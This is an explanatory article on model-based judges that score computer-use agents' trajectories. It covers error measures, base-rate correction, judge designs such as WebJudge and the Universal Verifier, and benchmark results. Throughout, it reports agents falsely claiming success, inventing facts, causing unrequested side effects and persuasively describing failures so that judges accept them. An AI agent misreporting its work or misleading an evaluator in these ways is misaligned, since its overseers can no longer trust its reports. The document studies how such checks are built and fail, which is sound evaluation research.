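# Model-based judges for scoring computer-use agents

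## What a trajectory judge is and how its errors are counted

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its graphical interface by looking at screenshots and sending mouse clicks and keystrokes. A user gives it an instruction in ordinary language. The model requests an action, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, often a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions and writes a text reply to the user. Anthropic calls this cycle the agent loop in *Computer use tool*.

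The record of one attempt is a trajectory. It holds the instruction, the screenshots, the actions and usually the reasoning that the agent wrote before each action. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, write the steps as a sequence

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

where each o is an observation of the screen, each a is an action and each r is the agent's stated reason for it. A trajectory judge is a second model that reads this record and decides whether the agent did what the user asked. It is usually a vision-language model, meaning one that takes images as well as text. Papers also call it a verifier, evaluator, auditor or autorater.

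In one *AgentRewardBench* task, an agent must find a listing for a Google Pixel phone on a classifieds site and make an offer in a comment. A short trajectory might go like this. The first screenshot shows the home page, and the agent types "Google Pixel" into the search bar. The second shows a page of results, and the agent opens one. The third shows the listing with an empty comment box, and the agent types an offer and clicks submit. The last shows the page reloading. The agent then reports that it has posted the offer.

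That message does not settle whether the task succeeded. The listing might be for a phone case, or the site might have dropped the comment without a warning. A final screenshot of the comment under the right listing would be good evidence, but this one shows a half-loaded page, so the judge has little beyond the agent's word. A false success is a failed trajectory whose record reads as if the agent had completed the task. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that unsaved edits are a common source, because the new text is on the screen but is never saved to the file. Other failures are plainly visible but easy to miss. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) shows a 115-step recording of someone making a logo in two graphics programs. The instruction calls for a triangle, but the recording shows a pentagon, which is then recoloured and exported exactly as requested.

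### Why many tasks have no state checker

The older way to decide success is with a state checker, a program written for one task that reads files, settings or databases after the agent has finished. On a classifieds site that the researchers host themselves, such a program could look in the site's database for a new comment under the right listing. Its verdict is repeatable and does not depend on what the agent wrote about its own work.

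Researchers can't access a live website's database, and the site's content changes from week to week. Some tasks also have several valid outcomes. A correct spreadsheet may list its records in any order, and a logo can satisfy a request without matching a reference image. The agent in the Pixel example might find a suitable listing that the checker's author didn't anticipate. In 2025, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the official rules of five web benchmarks with expert reviews and found that the rules accepted only 56% of the runs that the experts considered successful. A checker can't score stored recordings, because the machine that produced them no longer exists in the state the agent left it.

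Checking scripts also take a lot of work to write and maintain. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark of 369 desktop and web tasks, needed a prepared starting state and a checking script for every task, and the scripts use 134 different evaluation functions. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, released a revised version after about ten people had spent two months working through more than 300 pieces of feedback. The research group Epoch AI, in its review *OSWorld*, found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, including checkers that were too strict or too lax. Longer tasks probably make these problems worse. The successor benchmark, which Epoch AI describes in *OSWorld 2.0*, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and its checkers grade many weighted checkpoints per task.

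People can review trajectories instead, but they are slow. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used roughly 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 trajectories reliably, or about 47 minutes each. Three people read each trajectory, and senior reviewers settled disagreements.

### What a judge receives and returns

The protocol in *OSReward*, from July 2026, is a fairly typical simple case. The judge receives the instruction, the text of every action with the agent's reasoning, and the last five screenshots. It writes a brief explanation and then one word, SUCCESS or FAIL. The prompt includes a warning that the agent's history may contain false claims of success. It also has rules for some borderline cases. A task counts as a failure if the agent supplied a correct answer from memory rather than from the screen, or if a login wall permanently blocked the task. Other judges read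 hundreds of screenshots, or use tools to search the record or inspect the machine. The judge in *VeriCUA* may also abstain when the evidence is insufficient.

The rule about login walls is debatable, since an agent without a password has done nothing wrong. To account for this, the judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) returns two labels. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process label records how well the agent acted given what it could control. To compute the process label, the judge scores the agent against a rubric, a list of separately scored requirements drawn from the instruction, and divides the points earned by the points available on the requirements that apply. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall gets full process credit and a failed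 outcome. Error counts mostly concern the outcome label, which is either yes or no.

Researchers use such verdicts to score agents where no checker exists and to select training data. The pipeline in *Fara-1.5* (2026) keeps a run on a live website only if a judge gives it a process score of at least 0.8, and uses other judges to check for wasted steps and for actions that needed the user's approval. A judge can also work while the agent is running. If it detects the agent repeatedly clicking a disabled button, the surrounding software can steer the agent elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a numerical reward, the verdict can supply that reward. Sun, Cheng and colleagues calculate that even a modest run of 200 updates, with 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each task, makes 51,200 calls to the judge.

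### The confusion matrix and the measures drawn from it

To measure a judge, researchers collect trajectories whose true outcome they know, usually from human reviewers, and compare. Suppose that people have labelled 100 trajectories, 40 of them successes, and that a judge has read the same 100. The four possible combinations form a confusion matrix:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
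| Truly succeeded | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Truly failed | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

All the usual measures come from these four cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success recall | Share of true successes that the judge accepts | 38 / 40 | 95% |
| Failure recall | Share of true failures that the judge rejects | 45 / 60 | 75% |
| False-positive rate | Share of true failures that the judge accepts | 15 / 60 | 25% |
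| Precision | Share of accepted runs that truly succeeded | 38 / 53 | 72% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | (38 + 45) / 100 | 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the two recalls | (95% + 75%) / 2 | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | (0.83 − 0.494) / (1 − 0.494) | 0.66 |

Statisticians call success recall "sensitivity" and failure recall "specificity". This judge is lenient because it accepts 25% of the failures and rejects only 5% of the successes.

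Kappa measures how much the judge and the human raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The judge accepts 53% of the runs, and the human raters call 40% of them successes. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, both would be success for 0.53 × 0.40 = 21.2% of runs and failure for 0.47 × 0.60 = 28.2%, so they would agree on 49.4% of runs by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining 50.6% that the judge achieves. Zero means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Rosset and colleagues favour it because they treat the judge as one more human rater, and kappa can also describe how well two people agree.

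Plain accuracy can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. Only 30% of the runs in the hard subset of *OSReward* are successes, so a judge that rejected every run would be right 70% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, as for any judge that always gives the same verdict. For some purposes, precision, the share of accepted runs that actually succeeded, matters more. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues made it their main measure because a team that trains an agent on accepted runs will train it on every wrongly accepted failure, while a wrongly rejected success only means one fewer training example.

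Papers also differ in how they treat missing verdicts. *AgentHorizon* counts a malformed or absent answer as an error, whether or not the run succeeded. *VeriCUA* counts an abstention as a rejection, which can lower success recall but never failure recall. *OSReward* counts unscored runs as errors when computing accuracy but excludes them from both recalls. These differences hardly matter for a judge that nearly always answers, but recalls from different papers are not directly comparable if the judge often abstains.

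### Why the base rate matters

The two recalls describe the judge. Precision also depends on the agent, because it changes with the share of runs that truly succeed, known as the base rate. So does the success rate that a benchmark reports when a judge does the scoring. Call the true success rate p. The judge accepts most of the true successes and, by mistake, some of the failures:

measured rate = p × success recall + (1 − p) × (1 − failure recall)

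The judge in the table has a recall of 0.95 on successes and 0.75 on failures. If an agent truly succeeds on 20% of its tasks, the judge correctly accepts 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% of all runs and wrongly accepts 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%. The measured success rate is 39%, nearly double the true rate, and only 49% of the accepted runs are real successes (the judge's precision). If the agent truly succeeds on 80% of its tasks, the measured rate is 81% and the precision is 94%.

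| True success rate | Measured rate | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5% | 17% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 39% | 49% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 60% | 79% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 81% | 94% | 0.71 |
| 95% | 91.5% | 99% | 0.53 |

Balanced accuracy is 85% in every row. Kappa changes with the mix of outcomes, so a kappa measured on one set of trajectories does not apply to a set with a different mix.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the general result that an imperfect judge overstates an agent's success rate when the true rate is below (1 − failure recall) / (2 − success recall − failure recall) and understates it when the true rate is above that point. For this judge, the point is 83%. A lenient judge therefore inflates scores most on hard tasks with weak agents, where there are many failures it can mistake for successes. It also shrinks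 differences between scores. With this judge, a true gain of ten points is measured as seven, because the measured rate rises by only (success recall + failure recall − 1) = 0.70 points for each true point.

### Recovering the true rate, and when not to try

Anyone who knows the two recalls can solve the formula for p:

true rate = (measured rate − (1 − failure recall)) / (success recall + failure recall − 1)

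A measured 39% gives (0.39 − 0.25) / 0.70 = 20%, the correct rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on the same problem in medicine, estimating how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes.

In practice the recalls are estimated from a calibration set of runs that both people and the judge have labelled, so their uncertainty carries over to the corrected success rate. Suppose the 39% comes from 500 judged runs, and the recalls from 100 true successes and 100 true failures. The large-sample formula of Lee and colleagues then gives a 95% interval of about 12 points either side of 20%. Judging an unlimited number of further runs would only narrow this to about 10 points either side, because most of the uncertainty comes from the failure recall.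 When the two recalls sum to barely more than 1, the correction divides by a number close to zero, so small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. For the judge in this example, a measured rate below 25% would give a negative corrected rate, a sign of sampling noise or of recalls that do not fit the runs in question.

The correction still works if the base rate differs between the calibration set and the new runs, but it assumes that the judge's recalls stay the same. That assumption is doubtful when the calibration runs come from one agent and the new runs from another. Suppose agent A truly succeeds on 50% of tasks and the judge has its usual recalls of 0.95 on successes and 0.75 on failures. Agent B truly succeeds on 45% but describes its failures more persuasively, so the judge catches only 55% of them. The measured success rates are 60% for A and 67.5% for B, so the weaker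 agent already appears better. Correcting both rates with A's recalls gives 50% for A and about 61% for B, which increases B's false lead from 7.5 points to nearly 11.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data, though for written answers to exam questions rather than computer use. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large's raw verdicts as judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared recalls put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind). The judge's two recalls summed to 1.38 on Qwen's answers and 1.09 on Gemma's.

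Estimating the recalls separately for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then stretched from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, did better, getting the direction right but still overstating Gemma's lead, at about 15 points. It starts from each model's human-labelled success rate and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. Fiedler advises publishing both recalls, with intervals, for every model compared, and making a weaker claim when they are low or differ. That requires human labels for each agent, so a judge saves less human work in comparisons than it first appears to.

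## How prompted judges are built

A prompted judge is usually an off-the-shelf model that follows written instructions. Its designer chooses which parts of the trajectory the model reads, which rules it applies and how many calls to split the work across. Between 2024 and 2026, the main designs went from one call per trajectory to about 65.

### One screenshot and the list of actions

Two designs from early 2024 became the usual points of comparison. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the simpler one, in two versions. In the end-to-end version, GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model at the time, receives the instruction, the list of actions, the last screenshot and the agent's reply to the user. It writes out its reasoning and then a verdict of success or failure.

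The prompt for web tasks has different rules for different kinds of request. If the user wanted information, the agent's reply must contain it or state that it is unavailable. If the user wanted to reach a page or change some content, the judge uses only the actions and the final page. The prompt also includes a warning about skipped steps. For example, an agent asked for a shop's most-searched items should sort the list by number of searches, because an answer read off an unsorted list is likely to be wrong.

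The second version uses two models. A vision-language model, the captioner, describes the screenshot in text. A text-only model then reads the description, the instruction and the actions, and gives the verdict. This design lets people run the judge cheaply on their own machines with open-weight models, and read the description to trace the source of a wrong verdict. Open models described screenshots poorly in 2024, so Pan and colleagues fine-tuned one on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions written by GPT-4V and checked by people. They also gave it the text that a character-recognition program found on the screen.

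The captioner does not receive the user's instruction, because Pan and colleagues found that including it made the captioner invent more details that were relevant to the task but not on the screen. If the task were to put a blue mug in a shopping basket, for example, the captioner might report a blue mug in the basket when the basket is empty, and the text-only model could not detect the error. Withholding the instruction has a drawback, since a caption cannot hold everything in a screenshot and the instruction would indicate what to look for.

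Because the captioner does not see the instruction, its caption may leave out the detail that matters. In one failed case, the verdict depended on a driving time, but the caption omitted it and labelled the public-transport time as the driving time. Clicks are also a problem because an agent that works from pixels records them as screen coordinates, which are meaningless without the screenshot.

Both versions usually take only the last screenshot. Adding earlier screenshots did not improve the verdicts in preliminary experiments, probably because models of the time handled long inputs badly. In the Google Pixel example, the last screenshot shows a half-loaded page. The action list would show that the agent typed an offer and clicked submit, but the judge could not determine whether the listing was for a phone or a phone case. For iPhone tasks, the judge instead compared the screen before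 and after each action and labelled the step as progress or not.

Pan and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from each judge on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites. For the judges built on GPT-4 and GPT-4V, they attributed about half of the errors to faulty reasoning, about 30% to ambiguous tasks or success criteria, and only 5–10% to misread screens or lost caption details. About a tenth of the correct verdicts also rested on wrong reasoning. For example, one judge correctly rejected a run about spending on food, but on the grounds that the agent had not added up the prices. The agent's actual mistake was including non-food orders.

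Other early judges used text instead of images. Lù and colleagues tested one called NNetNav, in which one model summarises how the text version of the page changed at each step. A second model reads the summaries and rates the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as success. Their own judge reads the actions, the agent's reasoning and the final page, and answers three questions in one reply: whether the agent succeeded, whether it took needless actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop.

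### Many screenshots and the agent's answer

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4V as the judge. It receives the instruction, the agent's final answer and either the last few screenshots or all of them, but not the list of actions. Agreement with human raters rose as the judge received more screenshots. Using all of them was practical because the agents could take at most 15 steps.

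Given all the screenshots, this judge could check that the Pixel listing was for a phone, but it would have to infer from the pages whether the agent clicked submit.

The prompt also has a rule for comparing the answer with the screenshots. If they contradict each other, the judge should trust the screenshots. If the answer includes something that no screenshot shows, the judge should trust the answer. This is somewhat reasonable, because a judge that sees only the last few frames will often miss the page where the agent found a fact. But a judge that follows the rule will usually accept an invented fact too, since no screenshot is likely to show it. The prompt also forbids assumptions based on information that is not in the screenshots, so the judge has to decide which rule applies.

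*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) identified invented claims in agents' final answers as a main cause of this judge's many false positives. In one example, a user wanted Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. The agent said it had listed cars near Kentwood, but the cars on its list were in Wisconsin and California.

The judge also agreed less with people as trajectories grew longer, and OpenAI's Operator, a web agent released in 2025, often produced more than 100 screenshots per task. When there are too many screenshots, the version of the judge that Rosset and colleagues describe keeps only the last 30 by default, so it loses the early evidence on long tasks.

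### Selecting the screenshots first

To deal with both problems, Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, which works in three stages:

1. A model reads only the instruction and lists the key points that it explicitly states.
2. The model looks at each screenshot separately, describes it and scores from 1 to 5 how well it shows necessary steps or evidence. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more.
3. The model reads the instruction, the key points, the full list of actions and the selected screenshots, and gives a verdict.

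One task is to find used Mercedes-Benz cars from model years 2004 to 2012 on a car-pricing site, sorted by price from highest to lowest. The key points are roughly the make, the years and the sort order. Operator set the year filter to 2001–2012. The screenshot of that filter should score highly in the second stage, and the final prompt requires filters to match the requested range exactly. The prompt's examples of failure include this same pair of ranges, so the prompt already contains the answer for this task. For other benchmarks, Xue and colleagues used a more general prompt without such examples.

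Some rules define success narrowly. If a task includes a word such as "cheapest" or "newest", the agent must use the site's sorting function, so an agent that read every price and correctly chose the lowest could fail. The original prompt makes an exception when the page already shows every available item, but the general prompt doesn't.

WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final answer, because some agents don't return one and Xue and colleagues wanted to keep invented claims out of the evaluation. They also expected a judge that mostly reads screenshots to be less biased towards text written by a similar model. There was some reason to expect this bias, because when He and colleagues tried three models as both agent and judge, each judge gave its highest score to the agent built on the same model.

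Because of this omission, WebJudge can miss errors when the user wanted an answer. Suppose a user asks how much tax is due on an income of $158,500, and the agent finds the right figure on a tax site but reports a different one. Every screenshot supports success, so WebJudge can't detect the mistake. It also can't detect when an agent finds the information but never reports it. An annotator for Rosset and colleagues described such a case, in which the agent found the right page of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps but did not give the user the list.

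A judge that scores each screenshot in isolation can miss a change between them. If the agent sets a filter correctly and later clears it by accident, the screenshot with the filter on looks like strong evidence of success, while the later one may look unremarkable. The judge would then have to detect the error from the extra click in the action list.

WebJudge needs one model call per screenshot plus two more. Xue and colleagues also trained a small model to do the scoring, so the larger model is called only twice. *StructAgent* (July 2026) follows WebJudge's protocol with Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open-weight model, as the judge.

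### The Universal Verifier

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues published in April 2026, consists of about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. Its main version runs on GPT-5.2. It reads the agent's answer, which WebJudge does not, and checks the answer's claims against the screenshots.

The model first writes the rubric from the instruction alone. In an early version, a single call wrote the rubric and scored the agent, and the model tended to write requirements that the agent had already met. Separating the two tasks removed this bias and made rubrics reusable. Microsoft publishes rubrics for all 609 tasks in its WebTailBench benchmark and has revised them once, so scores from the old and new rubrics are not strictly comparable. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) gives every task its own judging script, with tools that check the agent's answer against web pages.

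After a check for requirements that depend on one another, the model provisionally scores the agent using only the agent's written record, without screenshots.

**Matching screenshots to requirements.** The model then scores every screenshot against every requirement, which produces a relevance matrix. One task was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. Four rows of its matrix look like this:

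| Screenshot | Identify the face wash | Find it on Amazon | Proceed towards purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Later frames tend to score higher for later requirements. The verifier described by Rosset and colleagues keeps the few highest-scoring frames for each requirement, typically up to five. If frames tie, it keeps the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. Selecting frames separately for each requirement prevents one with dozens of relevant frames from crowding out one with a single relevant frame, which can happen in WebJudge because it pools all its selected frames. The limit can still discard evidence. If a task requires comparing the prices of eight hotels on eight separate pages, five frames won't cover them all.

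**Extracting evidence.** The model examines each selected screenshot and writes down what it shows about the requirements in question.

Some requirements are conditional, such as buying ordinary blueberries only if organic ones are unavailable. The rubric marks these requirements, and the model uses the screenshots to decide which apply. The model also checks the rubric's other assumptions, since it wrote the rubric without seeing the websites.

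**Rescoring.** The model then scores the whole rubric again with the visual evidence. If the new score differs from the text-only score, the agent may have claimed something the screen does not support. In one case, an agent summarising a research paper reported a 6.2% improvement, although it had seen the paper's abstract, which gave 2.8%.

The rules for unsupported claims are nearly the reverse of those in the WebVoyager prompt. An agent loses points if a screenshot contradicts its claim, if the claim has no basis at all, or if the agent didn't look far enough. For example, an agent asked for the top-ranked ice hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference fails if it checks only one of the conference's two divisions. But an agent that has looked at all the relevant pages and found no online booking form may reasonably report that there isn't one. To apply this rule, the judge has to rely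 on general knowledge of what commonly exists, which may be wrong for an obscure site.

A separate pass looks for side effects, which are lasting changes that the user didn't request. In one case, a user wanted to compare delivery times for a car part on two sites, and the agent added the part to the shopping cart. A rubric based on the instruction would be unlikely to check for that.

Finally, the model decides whether the run succeeded and writes a report that locates and categorizes each error. To reduce random variation, the verifier can repeat the rescoring, side-effect and outcome steps several times, then take the median process score and the majority outcome verdict.

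A typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three requirements needed 65 calls, most of them in parallel. For the same trajectory, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Screenshots behind the verdict | Action list | Final answer | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-frame judge | The last one | Yes | Yes | 1, or 2 with a captioner |
| WebVoyager judge | The last few, or all | No | Yes | 1 |
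| WebJudge | Those scoring at least 3 out of 5 | Yes | No | 49 |
| Universal Verifier | The most relevant for each requirement | Yes | Yes | 65 |

All four depend on what appeared on the screen or in the agent's text. If a website silently fails to save a form, extra calls won't reveal the failure unless some page shows that the entry is missing.

### The process score and two ways a rubric goes wrong

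The process score is points earned divided by points available, counting only the requirements that apply. One user asked for the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on certain dates, or to be told if there were no flights. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing whether flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, for a score of 10/13, or 77%. If there had been no flights, the verifier would have dropped the seat-price requirement from both sums, and the same work on the other two requirements would have scored 9/9.

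Rubric design accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with human labels during development, according to Rosset and colleagues. One of their examples is a task to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite for the coming Saturday, and then find songs on Spotify by any of the performers. These are the scores that an older rubric and the improved one gave to the same run:

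| Requirement | Old rubric | Improved rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Event name, date, time and place | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ticket information | 0/1 | not included |
| Link to the event page | 0/1 | not included |
| List of performers | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Spotify search for an artist | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Three to five song titles per artist | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| Links to Spotify | 0/1 | not included |
| Total | 5/9 (56%) | 5/6 (83%) |

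The user did not ask for ticket information or for either kind of link. The old rubric required them anyway, so a satisfactory run scored below the usual pass mark of 80%. The fix was an instruction to grade only what the task calls for, but the improved rubric still requires a full list of performers and at least three songs, although the user asked only for songs by any of them.

Another mistake is to penalize the agent several times for one error. Suppose the agent had picked an event on the wrong Saturday, then correctly listed its performers and found their songs. A rubric that compares every step with the right event would give 0/6. The Universal Verifier instead scores each step on whether it was reasonable given what the agent had found so far. The agent would lose all three points for the event and keep the other three, for a score of 50%, though the outcome would be a failure under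 either method.

Rosset and colleagues give a real example of this. An agent had to find which member of two boy bands had the longest last name and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake over Kirkpatrick, which is one letter longer. The verifier took points off for the choice but not for looking up the chosen singer's net worth. A developer can then see that the agent made its mistake in comparing the names and did the lookup correctly.

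### What counts as the agent's fault

An agent can still get full process credit when it meets a login wall, a test that blocks automated visitors, a discontinued product or a fully booked restaurant, provided it reports the obstacle clearly. It loses credit for choosing the wrong product, reasoning badly, inventing claims, ignoring an available filter or giving up after one attempt. If a blocked agent finds another source and delivers the correct result, the outcome also counts as a success.

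These cases can be hard to tell apart. An empty page of search results looks much the same whether the shop has stopped selling the product or the agent searched for it badly. The judge may have to guess whether a better search would have worked, because the trajectory only records the searches the agent tried.

Judging the outcome also requires assumptions about what users want. Rosset and colleagues assume that most people care about the main purpose of a request. Someone who asks for a table through the booking site Resy will probably accept one through OpenTable, and users wouldn't mind if the agent rounded $5.95 to $6, but they would mind if it bought a warranty they didn't ask for. Some users have a reason to insist on one platform, such as a gift card, but may not mention it. WebJudge is much stricter about details, at least for filters. Two judges can therefore disagree about a trajectory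 even when both have read every screenshot correctly, and a judge's measured error rate depends partly on whether the human raters followed the same rules.

### Thirty-two experiments and an automated researcher

The paper's first author developed the Universal Verifier alone over three weeks and 32 experiments, measuring progress by agreement with human labels on 140 trajectories. Cohen's kappa for the outcome verdict rose from near zero to about 0.7.

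Rosset and colleagues then gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent received the verifier's code and the general design principles, but they had deleted all 2,000 lines of prompts. Its goal was to raise kappa, and the system automatically undid any change that increased the false-positive rate. After about a day, kappa levelled off at around 0.55. The paper describes this as about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is closer to 80% of the expert's 0.7.

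The expert's largest gains came from general rules. After seeing the verifier reject runs over trivial matters, such as whether an "apartment" is a "rental unit", the expert added a rule to separate quibbles from critical failures. The AI agent mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual cases. The comparison gives little evidence of whether the agent could have invented the overall design, because its starting code already contained the sequence of steps.

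When it started from the expert's finished prompts, the AI agent outperformed the expert's best result. Its most useful change was to give the process score to the model that produces the outcome verdict. If the score is 95% or more, that model must now identify a specific critical problem to return a failure verdict.

The true size of this gain is uncertain. Kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71 across repeated runs with identical prompts, mainly because the model wrote a different rubric each time. The AI agent once rejected a set of changes because kappa had fallen, then adopted them after rerunning the version without them and finding that its earlier high score had been lucky. The expert and the AI agent also developed their prompts on the same 140 trajectories that they used to measure progress, so a kappa of 0.7 is probably optimistic for new trajectories. The expert's version reached 0.58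 on a separate set of 106 trajectories labelled by outside annotators.

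## Judges measured against human labels

The first tests of trajectory judges, in 2024, measured plain agreement with reference labels. Pan and colleagues tested four judges on two collections of runs. In the WebArena collection, a GPT-4-based agent attempted the benchmark's tasks, and the benchmark's own checking scripts labelled the results. In the Android collection, three trained agents attempted 120 tasks, and people labelled the results. This collection also included human demonstrations.

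| Judge | Agreement with WebArena's scripts | Agreement with people on Android |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| Captioner and GPT-4 | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Captioner and Mixtral | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Qwen-VL-chat | 68.0% | 70.2% |

The paper's headline range, 74.4% to 92.9%, leaves out Qwen-VL-chat, an open-weight model that served as a baseline.

The agent succeeded on only 15.6% of the WebArena tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have matched the scripts about 84% of the time, more often than any of the four judges did. A judge can also match the scripts often while many of the runs it accepts are failures. If the best judge, at 82.1% agreement, accepted 80% of the true successes, it would also have accepted about 17.5% of the failures. Because failures were so common, only 46% of the runs it accepted would have been real successes. Some of the disagreements were probably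 script errors, since such scripts reject many valid solutions.

The Android result doesn't depend on scripts. The three better judges also ranked the three agents and the human demonstrators by success in the same order as the human labels did. This was a fairly easy test because one of the agents almost never succeeded.

Two other early judges had similar figures. In 2024, He and colleagues compared the WebVoyager judge with human labels on 300 tasks. The judge agreed with the labels 85.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, according to Rosset and colleagues. In 2025, Xue and colleagues reported 85.7% agreement for WebJudge running on OpenAI's o4-mini, against 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge. The 2024 WebVoyager figures imply chance agreement of about 51%, which fits a fairly even mix of successes and failures, so a lopsided mix can't explain the 85.3% agreement.

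### Precision on web tasks

In 2025 Lù and colleagues measured precision instead. Their benchmark has 1,302 trajectories from 351 tasks. The tasks come from WebArena, VisualWebArena (where images matter), AssistantBench (which uses live websites), and WorkArena and the harder WorkArena++, which cover office work on the ServiceNow platform. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3. Six researchers who work on web agents labelled the trajectories. They read the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and could open the website when the screenshots were inconclusive.

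After setting aside 196 trajectories for development, Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on the other 1,106. None reached 70% precision. These are some of the results, with the benchmarks' official checking rules for comparison:

| Judge | Precision | Success recall |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues' design, GPT-4o, page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Lù and colleagues' design, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
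| Lù and colleagues' design, Qwen2.5-VL, page as text | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Pan and colleagues' captioner design, GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

Precision depended heavily on the tasks, ranging from 54.5% to 64.8% on VisualWebArena and from 77.3% to 100% on WorkArena. No judge was best on every benchmark.

The same judge can have a precision below 70% and an agreement of 85% with human labels. Rosset and colleagues counted 356 successes among the 1,302 trajectories, or 27%. If the test trajectories had the same mix, the GPT-4o judge accepted 227 of the 273 successes and 98 of the 727 failures in every 1,000 runs. That makes 856 correct verdicts, or 86% agreement, almost exactly the figure Xue and colleagues reported for WebJudge. The same calculation gives 83% for Pan and colleagues' captioner design, close to its 82.1% on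 WebArena. So most of the apparent decline between 2024 and 2025 came from reporting precision instead of agreement.

Easy cases also raised the agreement figures. The agent ran out of steps in 707 of the 1,302 trajectories, and 94% of those runs failed. A rule that accepted every run the agent ended itself and rejected the rest would be right on 75% of all trajectories, with a precision of 52% and a success recall of 88%. NNetNav had about the same precision and a lower recall, even though it used page summaries.

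The errors were large enough to change the ranking of agents. On WebArena, the GPT-4o agent succeeded on 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent on 33.3%, according to human labels. The GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, which reversed their order. In this case, the judge didn't favour the agent built on its own model. It also overstated most of the other success rates, although it understated two of the four on WorkArena++.

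Many of the wrongly accepted runs had obvious faults. In one, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that it had bought it. In another, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened one from the first row but described it as the correct item, and a judge without the screenshot repeated the claim. A third agent had the right driving time on its screen but reported that the task was impossible. The judge noted the displayed time and accepted the run.

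### Desktop tasks and the choice of prompt

In October 2025, *CUARewardBench*, by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, extended this kind of test to desktop software. It has 272 trajectories from OSWorld, produced by seven agents with success rates on that benchmark from 25.9% to 50.8%. The team kept only runs of fewer than 25 steps, and dropped tasks that no agent had solved or that at least eight of the ten agent configurations had solved. Human annotators labelled the runs instead of OSWorld's scripts, and found 139 successes and 133 failures. A run failed if it did not reach the state the user had asked for, or if it left unwanted changes that someone would have to undo.

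The team tested seven open-weight models, since it was looking for judges cheap enough for large-scale training. GLM-4.5V, the largest, did best. It behaved quite differently under two prompts borrowed from earlier projects:

| Prompt | Success recall | Failure recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | 92.8% | 70.7% | 76.8% | 82.0% |
| SE-WSM | 77.0% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 80.1% |

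A judge's leniency depends partly on its prompt. ZeroGUI's prompt has the model describe each screenshot and then decide whether the task succeeded. The SE-WSM prompt also has it identify redundant steps, the first error and better actions, and a model that has just listed flaws is more likely to reject the run. Switching from the ZeroGUI prompt to the SE-WSM prompt changed the same model from lenient to slightly strict but hardly affected its overall accuracy.

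The precision of 82.9% is higher than in the web results, but about half of these runs were successes, which raises precision. If 27% had been successes, as in Lù and colleagues' collection, the same recall on successes and on failures would give a precision of about 64%.

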